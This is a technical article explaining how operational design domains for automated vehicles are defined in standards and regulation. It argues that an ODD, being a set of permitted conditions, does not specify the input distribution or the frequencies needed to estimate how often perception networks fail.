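# Operational design domains and the distribution of inputs to automated driving systems

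## What an operational design domain is, and what an input distribution is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the makers of an automated vehicle intend it to drive itself, such as particular roads, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. Manufacturers use it to tell buyers where a system works, and engineers plan tests around it. An input distribution gives the probability that each possible sensor reading will reach the software. Anyone who wants to state how often a learned component will fail on the road needs an input distribution, but a development team usually has only a written ODD.

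### Automated driving systems and their levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that issued its standard J3016 in 2014 and revised it in April 2021. The revised standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

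In both texts, an automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Only Levels 3 to 5 qualify. A Level 3 system may request that a person take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. One example is a traffic-jam feature for freeways, which needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without a person's help when it cannot continue the trip. A ride-hailing service confined to one mapped part of a city would be Level 4. A Level 5 system must do the same, with no restriction on where the vehicle may go. Its ODD is unlimited and there is little to write down,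 so the ISO standard for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the clarity J3016 provides and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by it, though they add that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. Automated driving has also moved from voluntary standards into regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

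### The ODD and the operational domain

J3016 defines the ODD of a driving automation system, or of a single feature of one, as the "operating conditions under which" it "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". An ISO vocabulary of transport terms gives a typical example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

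An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed the system to handle, whether or not the vehicle ever meets them. The conditions the vehicle actually meets are its operational domain. The two usually differ, and ASAM's *OpenODD*, an automotive standards association's language for writing machine-readable ODDs, describes confusing them as a known misuse of terms. A vehicle built for dry roads leaves its ODD when heavy snow falls, even if it stays on the same road. ASAM also corrects the smaller mistake of giving one feature several ODDs. Each feature has exactly one, so a fair-weather motorway feature that works around the clock has a single ODD that includes day and night.

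Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 does not define "operating condition" or relate the ODD to the operational domain. He addresses this by defining the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, specified by a finite list of statements. His example has three statements: the system drives on motorways, pedestrians are prohibited there, and the system drives at up to 60 km/h. Infinitely many situations may satisfy even this short list.

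The ODD is a subset of the operational domain if the latter includes everything that road vehicles could meet anywhere, as Shakeri intends. This may not be true if the operational domain covers only what one vehicle meets in one city, since an ODD can permit snow in a place where it never snows. For statistical purposes, the narrower definition is the useful one, in which the operational domain is whatever the vehicle actually meets, inside or outside its ODD.

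The properties that such statements mention, such as road type, rainfall or the presence of pedestrians, are called attributes, and standards bodies have arranged them in long hierarchies. Neither the J3016 definition nor Shakeri's three statements cover how often a condition occurs.

### What a perception network receives

The part of an ADS that turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings is usually one or more deep neural networks. Their input is numbers rather than descriptions such as "motorway" or "light rain". A colour camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels delivers about 6.2 million numbers per image, three for each pixel. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, delivers a point cloud, a list of positions in space from which the pulses came back. The networks have to work out from this data, for example, which pixels are road or where the pedestrians are.

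If each number in a camera image can take 256 values, the count of possible images has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record. A probability distribution over the inputs describes which images can occur and how likely they are. Because any one exact image is so unlikely, it is more useful to discuss the probabilities of sets of images, such as the chance that the next image contains a cyclist, or a cyclist at dusk behind a wet lens. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs that can occur at all. The frequencies are the way probability is spread over that set, high for some kinds of input and very low for others. Two distributions can have the same support but very different frequencies.

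*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a 2023 paper by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, relates the ODD to two distributions. The first, called the ODD distribution, covers properties of the world that people can name, such as weather, road features and road users. The second covers sensor data and depends on the first. A camera and a lidar on the same car typically share the first distribution and differ in the second. The ODD itself, in the J3016 sense, is a set of conditions with no probabilities attached, so it does not specify either distribution. Developers do not observe the distributions directly. They have only samples, in their training, validation and test sets, and these may differ systematically from the real distribution.

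### Two towns, one ODD

Suppose a shuttle's ODD allows it to operate day and night in rain up to 10 mm/h, and an operator runs it in two towns. It rains during 3% of service hours in the first town and 30% in the second, but never above the limit, so both towns satisfy the ODD. Of a million images recorded at regular intervals in each town, about 30,000 come from rainy hours in the first and about 300,000 in the second. If the shuttle's pedestrian detector does worse in rain and the towns are otherwise alike, it will miss more people in the second town, even though the software and the ODD are the same in both.

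Even with the same number of wet hours, the two towns could have different kinds of rain. One might get mostly drizzle and the other mostly short downpours of 9 mm/h, and both are within the limit of "up to 10". A third town, in a desert, might have no rain at all and would still comply. So the ODD does not quite give the support of the input distribution either. It limits the conditions the system should have to handle, but does not specify which of them a particular vehicle will ever encounter.

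The comparison with a support has a basis in the technical literature. Some researchers now construct ODDs from recorded data instead of writing them by hand, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) connects that task to statistical support estimation, a family of methods that draw a boundary around a set of sample points. One such method estimates the density of the points and keeps the region where it exceeds a threshold. This discards the frequencies, which cannot be recovered from the region.

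An input can be inside the ODD but unlike the data used to train the network. Inputs that resemble the training data are usually called "in-distribution". A wet night is inside the shuttle's ODD, but if the developers trained the detector on dry afternoons, images of a wet night are not in-distribution for it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) specifies that the surrounding system should pass on only inputs that are both in-ODD and in-distribution. It also bases the performance requirements for a learned component on the joint distribution of the component's inputs and outputs. A validated ODD serves partly to characterise that distribution, since developers can use it to decide where to sample.

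The input distribution can change while the ODD stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on city streets after many detection datasets had been collected. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. An ODD written as "urban roads with pedestrians and cyclists" might cover scooters without any edit, or might unintentionally exclude them, but the images reaching the network change in either case.

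Abrecht and colleagues adopt a common characterisation of risk as exposure multiplied by severity, where exposure is how often a vehicle meets a condition. A rare event with grave consequences can therefore pose as much risk as a common one with mild consequences. This is a reason to estimate frequencies for rare conditions too, although they are the hardest to estimate.

### The operational profile

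Software engineers faced a version of this problem well before neural networks drove cars. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, observe that any non-trivial program has far too many input combinations to test one by one, and that changing a single bit among thousands may turn an input that works into one that fails. They therefore treat the inputs as random and specify which ones occur and with what relative frequencies. This specification is called the operational profile. The idea goes back to a 1987 book by John Musa, Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto, though later authors commonly cite Musa's 1993 article "Operational Profiles in Software Reliability Engineering" for it. Musa (1996) recalls in *The Operational Profile* that the purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect real use.

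A failure rate has no meaning without a profile. Suppose a program fails on exactly one input and handles every other correctly. If that input turns up once in ten runs, the failure rate is 10%. If it turns up once in a million runs, the rate is one in a million, and if no user ever enters it, the rate is zero. The program is the same in all three cases, but the rate depends on how often users enter the failing input as well as on the code. This is why the standard definition of software reliability, which *Software Reliability Theory* reproduces, is the probability of running without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) likewise treats the population under study in software testing as every possible scenario of use, each with its frequency of occurrence.

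Musa and Ackerman have the tester select cases in proportion to the profile, record the running time between failures, and stop once there is enough confidence that the failure rate has fallen to the target. If the selection is strictly random according to the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate later seen in the field. Testers often deliberately run fewer repetitive cases to find faults sooner, which makes failures more frequent in testing than in use. In their example project, Musa and Ackerman correct for this by expecting half the measured failure rate in operation, which they can do because they know how the test differs from the profile.

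*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the operational profile to neural networks. It defines the profile as a probability density over every input the network could receive, and measures reliability by the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input. For a perception network, then, the operational profile is the input distribution in use. The paper also points out that accuracy on a test set estimates reliability in use only if the test set represents the profile, and that developers normally balance their training data so that the network performs well on every category. A balanced set for the shuttle, half dry and half wet, would not match the profile of either town.

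Engineers rely on the ODD because it exists early in the project, while the profile of a new vehicle is hard to obtain. In an interview study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one practitioner reported that ODDs heavily influence the requirements on data distribution. Engineers can sort camera images by the descriptions in the ODD, see which kinds are missing, and collect more of them. Because nobody can collect data in every context, the study concludes that sampling should cover the most common ODDs. Similarly, ASAM's list of things a data scientist should be able to do includes determining the exposure to a scenario, given an ODD, to know how much weight to give the scenario's result. Both tasks require an input distribution, because an ODD does not specify how often conditions occur.

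## How the standards describe roads, weather and traffic

An engineer writing an ODD can start from a published taxonomy, a hierarchy of attributes with broad headings at the top and specific properties below. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) is one such taxonomy, written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. Engineers usually call it PAS 1883. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that BSI can produce quickly and may later develop into a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author, and the steering group included the Met Office, the insurer AXA XL and the self-driving company Wayve.

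The taxonomy is for Level 3 and 4 systems and has three main branches. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the automated vehicle itself.

### Scenery

Scenery consists of zones, drivable area, junctions and three groups of structures. Zones are areas with unusual rules or conditions, such as school zones, geofenced areas (which have a boundary drawn on a map) and streets where tall buildings block positioning signals.

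The drivable area is the largest branch. The term covers more than roads because some vehicles, such as low-speed shuttles, use pedestrian paths and shared spaces. Its attributes are type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Khastgir announces five types but lists seven: motorways, radial roads (British A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. Geometry includes slopes, curve radius and road cross-section. Lane attributes include number, width, direction of travel, markings and purpose, such as bus lane or cycle lane.

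Several surface attributes directly affect what a camera or lidar records. The material may be loose (gravel), segmented (cobblestones) or uniform (asphalt). Damage can include cracks, potholes, ruts or swells. The surface may also be wet, icy, flooded, covered by snow or standing water, or dirty with leaves, oil or mud. Mirages are also listed because reflections from a hot road can affect the sensors.

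Roundabouts come in five kinds (normal, compact, double, large and mini), each with or without signals. There are also five kinds of intersection, from T-junctions to grade-separated ones, where one road passes over another. Special structures include bridges, tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings, and fixed structures include buildings, street lights and vegetation. Road works, detours and refuse collection count as temporary structures.

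The taxonomy records most scenery attributes as yes or no, and a few, such as lane width, as numbers. It records whether a system can handle B-roads and tunnels, but not how many kilometres of a service run along B-roads or through tunnels, although an operator could measure this on a map.

### Weather, light and connectivity

Khastgir describes the environmental attributes as many of those with the highest expected impact on an automated vehicle. How common they are is not a criterion, and volcanic ash has an entry of its own. For rain, snow and light, PAS 1883 gives these classes, with light in lux (lx), the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface:

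| Attribute | Class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Light | below 2.5 mm/h |
| Rain | Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Rain | Heavy | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Rain | Violent | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Rain | Cloudburst | above 100 mm/h |
| Snow | Light | visibility above 1 km |
| Snow | Moderate | visibility 0.5 to 1 km |
| Snow | Heavy | visibility below 0.5 km |
| Light | Day | above 2000 lx |
| Light | Low ambient light | 1 to 2000 lx |
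| Light | Night | below 1 lx |

The rain classes are optional, but an author has to give the intensity in mm/h and the time interval and area over which it is averaged, since the rate at the vehicle can be much higher than the average for its surroundings. "Heavy rain" includes both 8 mm/h and 49 mm/h, so an author whose system works in one but not the other needs a number instead of a class.

The snow classes are compulsory and are based on visibility, because snowfall rates are hard to measure meaningfully. Wind speed must be given in metres per second, both as an average, preferably over two to ten minutes, and as a gust value, which is the peak of the three-second average. Wind speeds may be sorted into the thirteen classes of the Beaufort scale, from calm to hurricane force. Particles in the air may be volcanic ash, mist or fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, or marine particles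 near a coast.

The light thresholds do not quite match everyday language. A street lit by lamps commonly measures several lux, so it counts as low ambient light rather than night, even at 2 a.m. A gloomy winter afternoon can fall into the same class. A description of an operational design domain can also include the sun's height, its position relative to the vehicle (in front, behind, left or right), the cloud cover, and artificial light from street lamps or oncoming vehicles. The sun's relative position affects glare and changes whenever the vehicle turns a corner.

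The environmental branch includes connectivity because some automated vehicles depend on outside signals. If a system needs these signals to drive safely, its ODD must name the types of communication (between vehicles, or between a vehicle and roadside equipment) and satellite positioning. Temperature, humidity, hail and freezing rain are optional in the 2020 text.

### Traffic and the vehicle itself

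The dynamic branch covers only traffic and the automated vehicle itself. Traffic, which includes parked vehicles, has five attributes: the density of road users, the volume of traffic, the flow rate, the types of road user, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The types must include animals and vulnerable road users, which Khastgir lists as pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people on mobility scooters. For the automated vehicle, only speed is compulsory. An ODD definition may also include fixed routes and the manoeuvres the vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes or turning right.

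Density, volume and flow rate are the closest PAS 1883 comes to a frequency, since a flow rate is a number of vehicles per unit of time. In an ODD, however, the flow rate is a limit. If a system may operate where up to 1,000 vehicles pass per hour, one operator might run it on a road that reaches 900 every morning, and another on a lane that never carries more than 50. Both comply, but the perception software in the first vehicle has far more cars to detect.

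### Weight, completeness and frequency

According to a one-sentence note in PAS 1883, all attributes have equal importance. The note doesn't explain what importance means. It is sensible advice to authors, who shouldn't leave out fog just because rain seems more pressing. But it would be a poor guide to how much testing each condition deserves, because a city vehicle passes pedestrian crossings many times a day and may never encounter volcanic ash.

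The taxonomy's list of attributes is a minimum. Authors may add attributes if the existing ones do not describe their environment well, provided the additions do not conflict with the existing ones. An ODD may also gain attributes and values during development.

Under a stricter rule, anyone who defines an ODD at a high level of the hierarchy must comply with all the sub-attributes below it, including those the ODD does not mention. An ODD that permits "roundabouts" with no further detail therefore covers all ten combinations of kind and signals, including double roundabouts without traffic lights. To exclude any of them, the author has to add detail. The rule does not specify how much of the driving will take place at each kind of roundabout.

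PAS 1883 neither requires nor suggests that an author state how often a value occurs. Several entries involve time, such as the averaging interval for wind and the distinction between permanent and temporary signs, but these define what a value means or which kinds of sign the system can handle. An author can complete them without knowing how many windy days or temporary signs the vehicle will meet.

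The treatment of combinations is similar. Khastgir advises developers to consider weather attributes together, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze, and allows an ODD to make one attribute depend on another. For example, an ODD might permit a system to drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. This rule specifies a joint condition but not a joint frequency, such as the share of fast motorway driving that takes place in the rain.

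There is a good reason for leaving frequencies out. PAS 1883 is meant to communicate what a system can and cannot do. Those capabilities stay the same wherever the vehicle goes, while the frequency of rain varies by place and season. A manufacturer that writes an ODD before it knows where it will sell the vehicle could not fill in the frequencies. The reason is weaker for some of the other ODD writers Khastgir has in mind. For example, a city council may write an ODD when it buys a shuttle service, and it can find out how often it rains in its city.

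### The Capri shuttle

An annex to PAS 1883 gives an example ODD from the Capri project's off-road shuttle trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, both as a checklist and as a set of short statements. The checklist marks every kind of public road "no" and shared space "yes". Lanes, signs and road edges do not apply. The shuttle may use straight and curved paths, slopes, and segmented or uniform surfaces. It may cross cracks and swells but not potholes or ruts, and it may not drive on ice or through floods.

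The written version adds weather conditions, allowing wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snow. It allows day, night, cloud and artificial light, and three groups of road users: vulnerable road users, animals and "non-motorized agents".

The classes help interpret these limits. A wind of 15 m/s is a "near gale" on the Beaufort scale. Rain of 10 mm/h is in the lower part of the heavy class, so neither "moderate rain" nor "heavy rain" would describe the limit correctly. In light or moderate snow, visibility is at least half a kilometre.

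The example does not follow all the rules in its own document. The rain limit has no averaging interval or area, although PAS 1883 requires both. The interval matters because a shower that averages 6 mm/h over an hour may exceed 10 mm/h for several minutes. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the written version allows them without that limit. Neither version includes a speed for the shuttle or an entry for fog. "Night" presumably means night and low ambient light, since otherwise the shuttle would have to stop at dusk. Khastgir's definition of vulnerable road users includes motorcyclists, so the rule on sub-attributes allows motorcycles in an ODD that otherwise mentions only traffic without motors. An example in an annex does not have to be complete, but these gaps could easily lead readers to different ODDs.

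Even a carefully written ODD would leave out how often each condition occurs. For example, the Capri ODD permits two types of surface, three slopes (up, down and level), day or night, and four levels of rain (none, light, moderate, and heavy up to 10 mm/h). These properties combine in 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 ways, all inside the ODD. Each combination of attribute values is an attribute cell, which contains every situation that fits the description. If a test team ran the same number of tests in each cell, three quarters of its tests would take place in rain, and a quarter in rain above 7.6 mm/h. Rain is much less frequent than that in London's parks. PAS 1883 does not recommend such a plan, but an ODD provides no other way to weight the cells.

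Even a narrow ODD for a production car can leave the mixture of inputs unspecified. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the conditions for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. A driver can activate it only on an Autobahn with at least two lanes, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with visible lane markings and no tunnels. Heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog and construction sites trigger a request for the driver to take over. A commuter in the same jam every morning and a family in a jam on the way to a holiday use the same ODD, but their cars receive different mixtures of images.

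### From the British list to the international standard

PAS 1883 had American counterparts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, published a list of ODD categories in 2018. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, followed in 2020 with a framework and a vocabulary for describing ODDs. Shakeri points out that the AVSC describes its vocabulary as "not intended to be comprehensive". He also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", arguing that an ODD belongs to a particular vehicle system, whereas the standards classify the properties of the world in which vehicles operate.

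The British list then informed an international standard, ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. The committee kept the three main branches and the statement that all attributes are equally important. It added entries for other countries and kinds of vehicle, including mobile work zones, ports, freight distribution centres, blurred lane markings and snowbanks at the side of the road. Many classifications that were compulsory in the British text became recommendations. The committee also kept the example of a speed limit that drops from 70 to 40 in rain, but changed the units to kilometres per hour.

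Air temperature was optional in 2020 but has its own clause in the ISO standard. The committee's 2022 draft, also titled *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, listed it as "outside air temperature", separate from weather. The published edition lists it as "ambient air temperature" under weather, along with wind, rain and snow.

The ISO standard also covers the format of an ODD, which the 2020 PAS excluded from its scope. Its chapter on the definition format covers human readability, statements that include, exclude or set conditions, relationships between attributes, and objective boundaries. (ASAM's machine-readable OpenODD is a separate project.) Anyone specifying an ODD must also provide an objective measurement for every attribute, so an entry such as "bad weather" would not be enough.

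The standard also defines the target operational domain (TOD), the set of conditions in which people will expect a system to operate. The TOD describes the place of deployment, whereas the ODD is a specification of a vehicle. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. An "operational domain" in the ISO sense is any set of operating conditions, even an artificial one for a test, so the term covers more than the conditions a vehicle actually meets.

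The clause on how the TOD relates to the ODD seems inconsistent. In one place the TOD is often the larger set, in another the ODD generally is, and in a third either may be. The clause's advice to developers is clearer. In practice, no ODD covers everything that can occur where the vehicle is deployed, so developers need an objective boundary and a way for the vehicle to stop safely or hand over when it crosses that boundary. If the TOD is the larger set, they need further measures to reduce the risk.

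The definition of a TOD does not provide for how often conditions occur, even though a TOD describes a place and could naturally include this. The wording is almost identical to the definition of an ODD, with "expected to operate" in place of "designed to function", so a TOD is also a set of conditions. The two towns with different amounts of rain would have different TODs only if some condition occurred in one town and never in the other.

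Under a new rule about zones, if an author includes a zone in the ODD, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless the author expressly excludes it. An ODD that names a real district comes closer to fixing an input distribution than one that lists road types, since anyone can go to the district and count what is there. But the ODD does not include those counts, and they change when the district does.

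The standard also allows a limit on time, for example "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". This restricts the length of each episode but not the number of episodes, so ten short downpours in a day would satisfy it. Similarly, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse how much of it the tests cover. A set with one scenario for each permitted value could score well on coverage without reflecting how often those values occur in normal driving.

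The ISO standard made much of PAS 1883 redundant, so BSI turned the PAS into a guide to applying ISO 34503. The guide, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025), was published on 13 March 2025. It leaves out the content that the standard had replaced, adds examples and explains the grammar of ODD statements in more detail. The scope that BSI circulated for consultation, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time, and additional attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. The 2020 edition is still the easiest place to see the thresholds together, but the ISO standard and the 2025 guide reflect current practice.

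The 2023 text of the ISO standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, is still the latest, and ISO's page lists it as the first edition. The April 2021 edition of J3016, which defines an ODD, is also still current in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, under the title *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. It may be replaced soon, since ISO lists its own version of the text as due for revision.

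### What manufacturers declare for approval

Standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them, but approval rules make an ODD compulsory. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries of the ODD itself and must describe the ODD in the information document that accompanies its application. The conditions the system must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, road and lane markings, the category of road and, where applicable, the geographical area. The manufacturer does not have to state in this list how often any of them occurs.

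Other parts of the same regulation do depend on frequencies. The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains within the ODD, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This rate depends on how often vehicles meet each condition, so the list of permitted conditions alone is not enough for a manufacturer to show that it meets the figure. The European Commission also distinguishes "reasonably foreseeable" situations from edge cases with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", which requires some knowledge of how often each occurs. When manufacturers choose parameters for test scenarios, they must support their assumptions with evidence, such as data from collection campaigns or real accidents, which can bring frequencies into the safety case, though not into the ODD.

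The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), gives the ODD a larger role in automated parking. The 2022 text limited automated parking to "predefined parking facilities", while the new one refers to parking "within an operational design domain". The manufacturer sets the maximum speed, up to 30 km/h, according to features of the ODD such as the narrowness of the parking area, and selects the relevant test scenarios on the same basis. The manufacturer's operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The relevant features are again physical, so a busy car park and a quiet one with the same layout could have the same declaration.

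The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, was adopted in June 2026 but cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months from the formal notice, dated 30 July, to object (United Nations, 2026). More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft of a parallel UN text, a global technical regulation, also requires them to describe the ODD and monitor their systems in service, according to the law firm Sidley.

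In September 2026, UN working groups were still revising the guidance on how to apply these rules. Under one proposed passage, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer that wants to operate in a new area might not need to change the ODD if the area falls within its existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or road users' behaviour were different. Under this wording, an operator could move a shuttle from a town where it rains during 3% of service hours to one where it rains during 30% without changing the ODD. Whether the manufacturer would also have to recalculate the failure rate depends on what "considered" means.

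## How a list of attributes becomes a yes-or-no test

People can argue about whether an ODD written in prose covers a particular wet slip road, but a simulator or a vehicle needs a definite answer. To produce one, ASAM's concept paper for the OpenODD language treats an ODD specification as a mapping from every possible combination of attribute values to true or false. The specification works like the condition in a database search. Situations that match it are inside the ODD, and all others are outside.

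### Attributes, units and statements

ASAM distinguishes the attributes in a taxonomy from the parameters that measure them. An attribute, such as rain, is either part of an ODD or not. Every parameter, such as rainfall rate, needs a unit unless it is a ratio.

Definitions link the attributes to a yes-or-no test. In one of ASAM's examples, heavy rain means more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across. In another, light rain means less than 5 mm/h with drops under 1 mm. A shower of 6 mm/h with drops under 1 mm fits neither definition, so an ODD that permits light rain and forbids heavy rain doesn't determine whether that shower is permitted.

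Thresholds also differ between sources. Khastgir's heavy class begins at 7.6 mm/h. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which formalises an ODD as a set of logical axioms, uses 0.77 cm/h, or 7.7 mm/h. A mistake in a number also changes the test. ASAM's example of adding a "too cold" attribute is written in two draft notations, with a limit of 20 °C in one and −20 °C in the other. At 10 °C, the attribute is true in the first and false in the second.

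Statements then include or exclude values. In one of the draft notations, they begin with "SUITABLE" or "UNSUITABLE", so "UNSUITABLE Up_slope" excludes uphill roads. A conditional statement, such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", restricts a combination of values. It rules out motorways in the rain but doesn't affect dry motorways or other roads in the rain. Khastgir includes the same rule in an example and warns that a checklist with one answer per attribute might not capture it.

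A speed limit that depends on the weather also makes an ODD gradual in practice. Under ASAM's example limit of 40 km/h in heavy fog, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h when the fog forms is outside its ODD, but it can return by slowing to 40 km/h.

### Conditions that nobody mentions

An ODD never lists everything, so its author needs a default for what is left out. Anything in the taxonomy that the author does not mention is inside the ODD under a permissive default and outside it under a restrictive one. A blank ODD therefore permits everything in the taxonomy if the default is permissive, and nothing if it is restrictive.

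The choice between a permissive and a restrictive default matters most when the taxonomy grows. Suppose it lists low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, and a later edition adds cloudbursts. A permissive ODD that does not mention cloudbursts then includes them, although nobody has edited the ODD or tested the vehicle in a cloudburst. ASAM recommends a restrictive default overall, in line with the J3016 definition, because engineers are unlikely to have designed a system for a feature they did not foresee. The drawback is that if an author forgets to mention weather, the vehicle is not permitted to drive in any weather.

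Shakeri uses the permissive default in his formal model, so if a specification does not mention road types, the system may drive on all of them. Two teams could read the same specification in opposite ways unless it states which default applies.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) takes a restrictive approach. It presents a template, based on the ISO taxonomy, written in Pkl, Apple's language for writing and checking configuration files. The template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and fills in 2.7 if the ODD's writer gives none. The direction of travel has no default, so the writer has to choose left or right before the software will accept the ODD, which catches some omissions that a general default would hide.

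### A small ODD as a function

Suppose a taxonomy has just two attributes, road type (motorway, A-road or minor road) and rainfall rate r in mm/h. An author writes a restrictive ODD under which a system may drive on motorways and A-roads, in rain up to 10 mm/h, but not on a motorway in the rain. An indicator function has the value 1 for members of a set and 0 for everything else. For this ODD it is:

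f(road, r) = 1 if the road is a motorway or an A-road, and r ≤ 10, and it is not the case that the road is a motorway and r > 0

f(road, r) = 0 otherwise

On a dry motorway, all three conditions hold, so f(motorway, 0) = 1. They also hold on an A-road in moderate rain, so f(A-road, 4) = 1. On a motorway in the same rain, the first two conditions hold but the third fails, so f(motorway, 4) = 0, even though the motorway was acceptable when dry and the rain was acceptable on the A-road.

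Now suppose that two operators buy vehicles with this ODD and never leave it. One runs long-distance services in a dry region, and the other makes local deliveries in a wet one. They divide their driving time as follows:

| Condition | f | Long-distance operator | Local operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, dry | 1 | 85% | 10% |
| A-road, dry | 1 | 12% | 60% |
| A-road, rain up to 10 mm/h | 1 | 3% | 30% |
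| Everything else | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under both distributions, f always equals 1. The local operator's vehicles spend ten times as large a share of their time in rain, but a calculation that uses only f cannot distinguish the two operators. Describing how time is divided among three conditions takes two numbers, because the shares add up to 100%, and f does not provide either one.

The function is more useful when combined with a distribution over driving conditions. If a third operator would meet rain on motorways during 4% of its planned driving and otherwise stay inside the ODD, the system would be available for 96% of that driving. In general, availability is the total probability of the conditions for which f = 1.

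ASAM sketches how to calculate the share of weather that is suitable for a vehicle that may drive in anything except snowfall. The program fetches the frequency of snow in Germany in 2020 from an external weather database and subtracts it from one. (The sample code mislabels the result as the percentage of unsuitable weather.) The ODD determines which weather to subtract, but not how often it occurs.

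### Counting the attribute cells

A real taxonomy has far more attribute cells than this example. The following count uses seven attributes from PAS 1883 with Khastgir's own classes, plus "none" for rain, snow and surface conditions:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, and five classes from light to cloudburst | 6 |
| Snow | none, light, moderate, heavy | 4 |
| Wind | the Beaufort scale | 13 |
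| Cloud | five levels from clear to overcast | 5 |
| Light | day, low ambient light, night | 3 |
| Road type | from motorway to shared space | 7 |
| Surface condition | none, and seven conditions such as icy or flooded | 8 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 262,080 cells, without counting junctions, lanes or traffic. A vehicle that spent one hour in each would need almost 30 years of continuous driving. A table with a yes-or-no answer for every cell would need one bit per cell, or about 33 kilobytes. A probability distribution over the same cells has 262,079 free numbers, and someone would have to measure or estimate each one.

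The count treats surface conditions as alternatives, but a road can be both wet and covered in leaves. Seven separate yes-or-no entries have 2⁷ = 128 combinations instead of 8, which raises the total to about 4.2 million. Some classes also overlap, so a sky with one eighth cloud cover fits both "clear" and "few clouds". This doesn't matter for the yes-or-no test if the ODD permits both, but anyone counting how often each cell occurs has to assign such a sky to one class.

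Many cells are impossible or nearly so, such as a mirage at night or a cloudburst during heavy snow. Rain and snow hardly ever fall from a clear sky, and excluding those combinations removes 50,232 cells and leaves 211,848. PAS 1883 doesn't list impossible combinations. Each combination counts as one cell however common it is, so a dry A-road under an overcast sky in a light breeze counts the same as a flooded slip road at night in a hurricane.

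### Rare events

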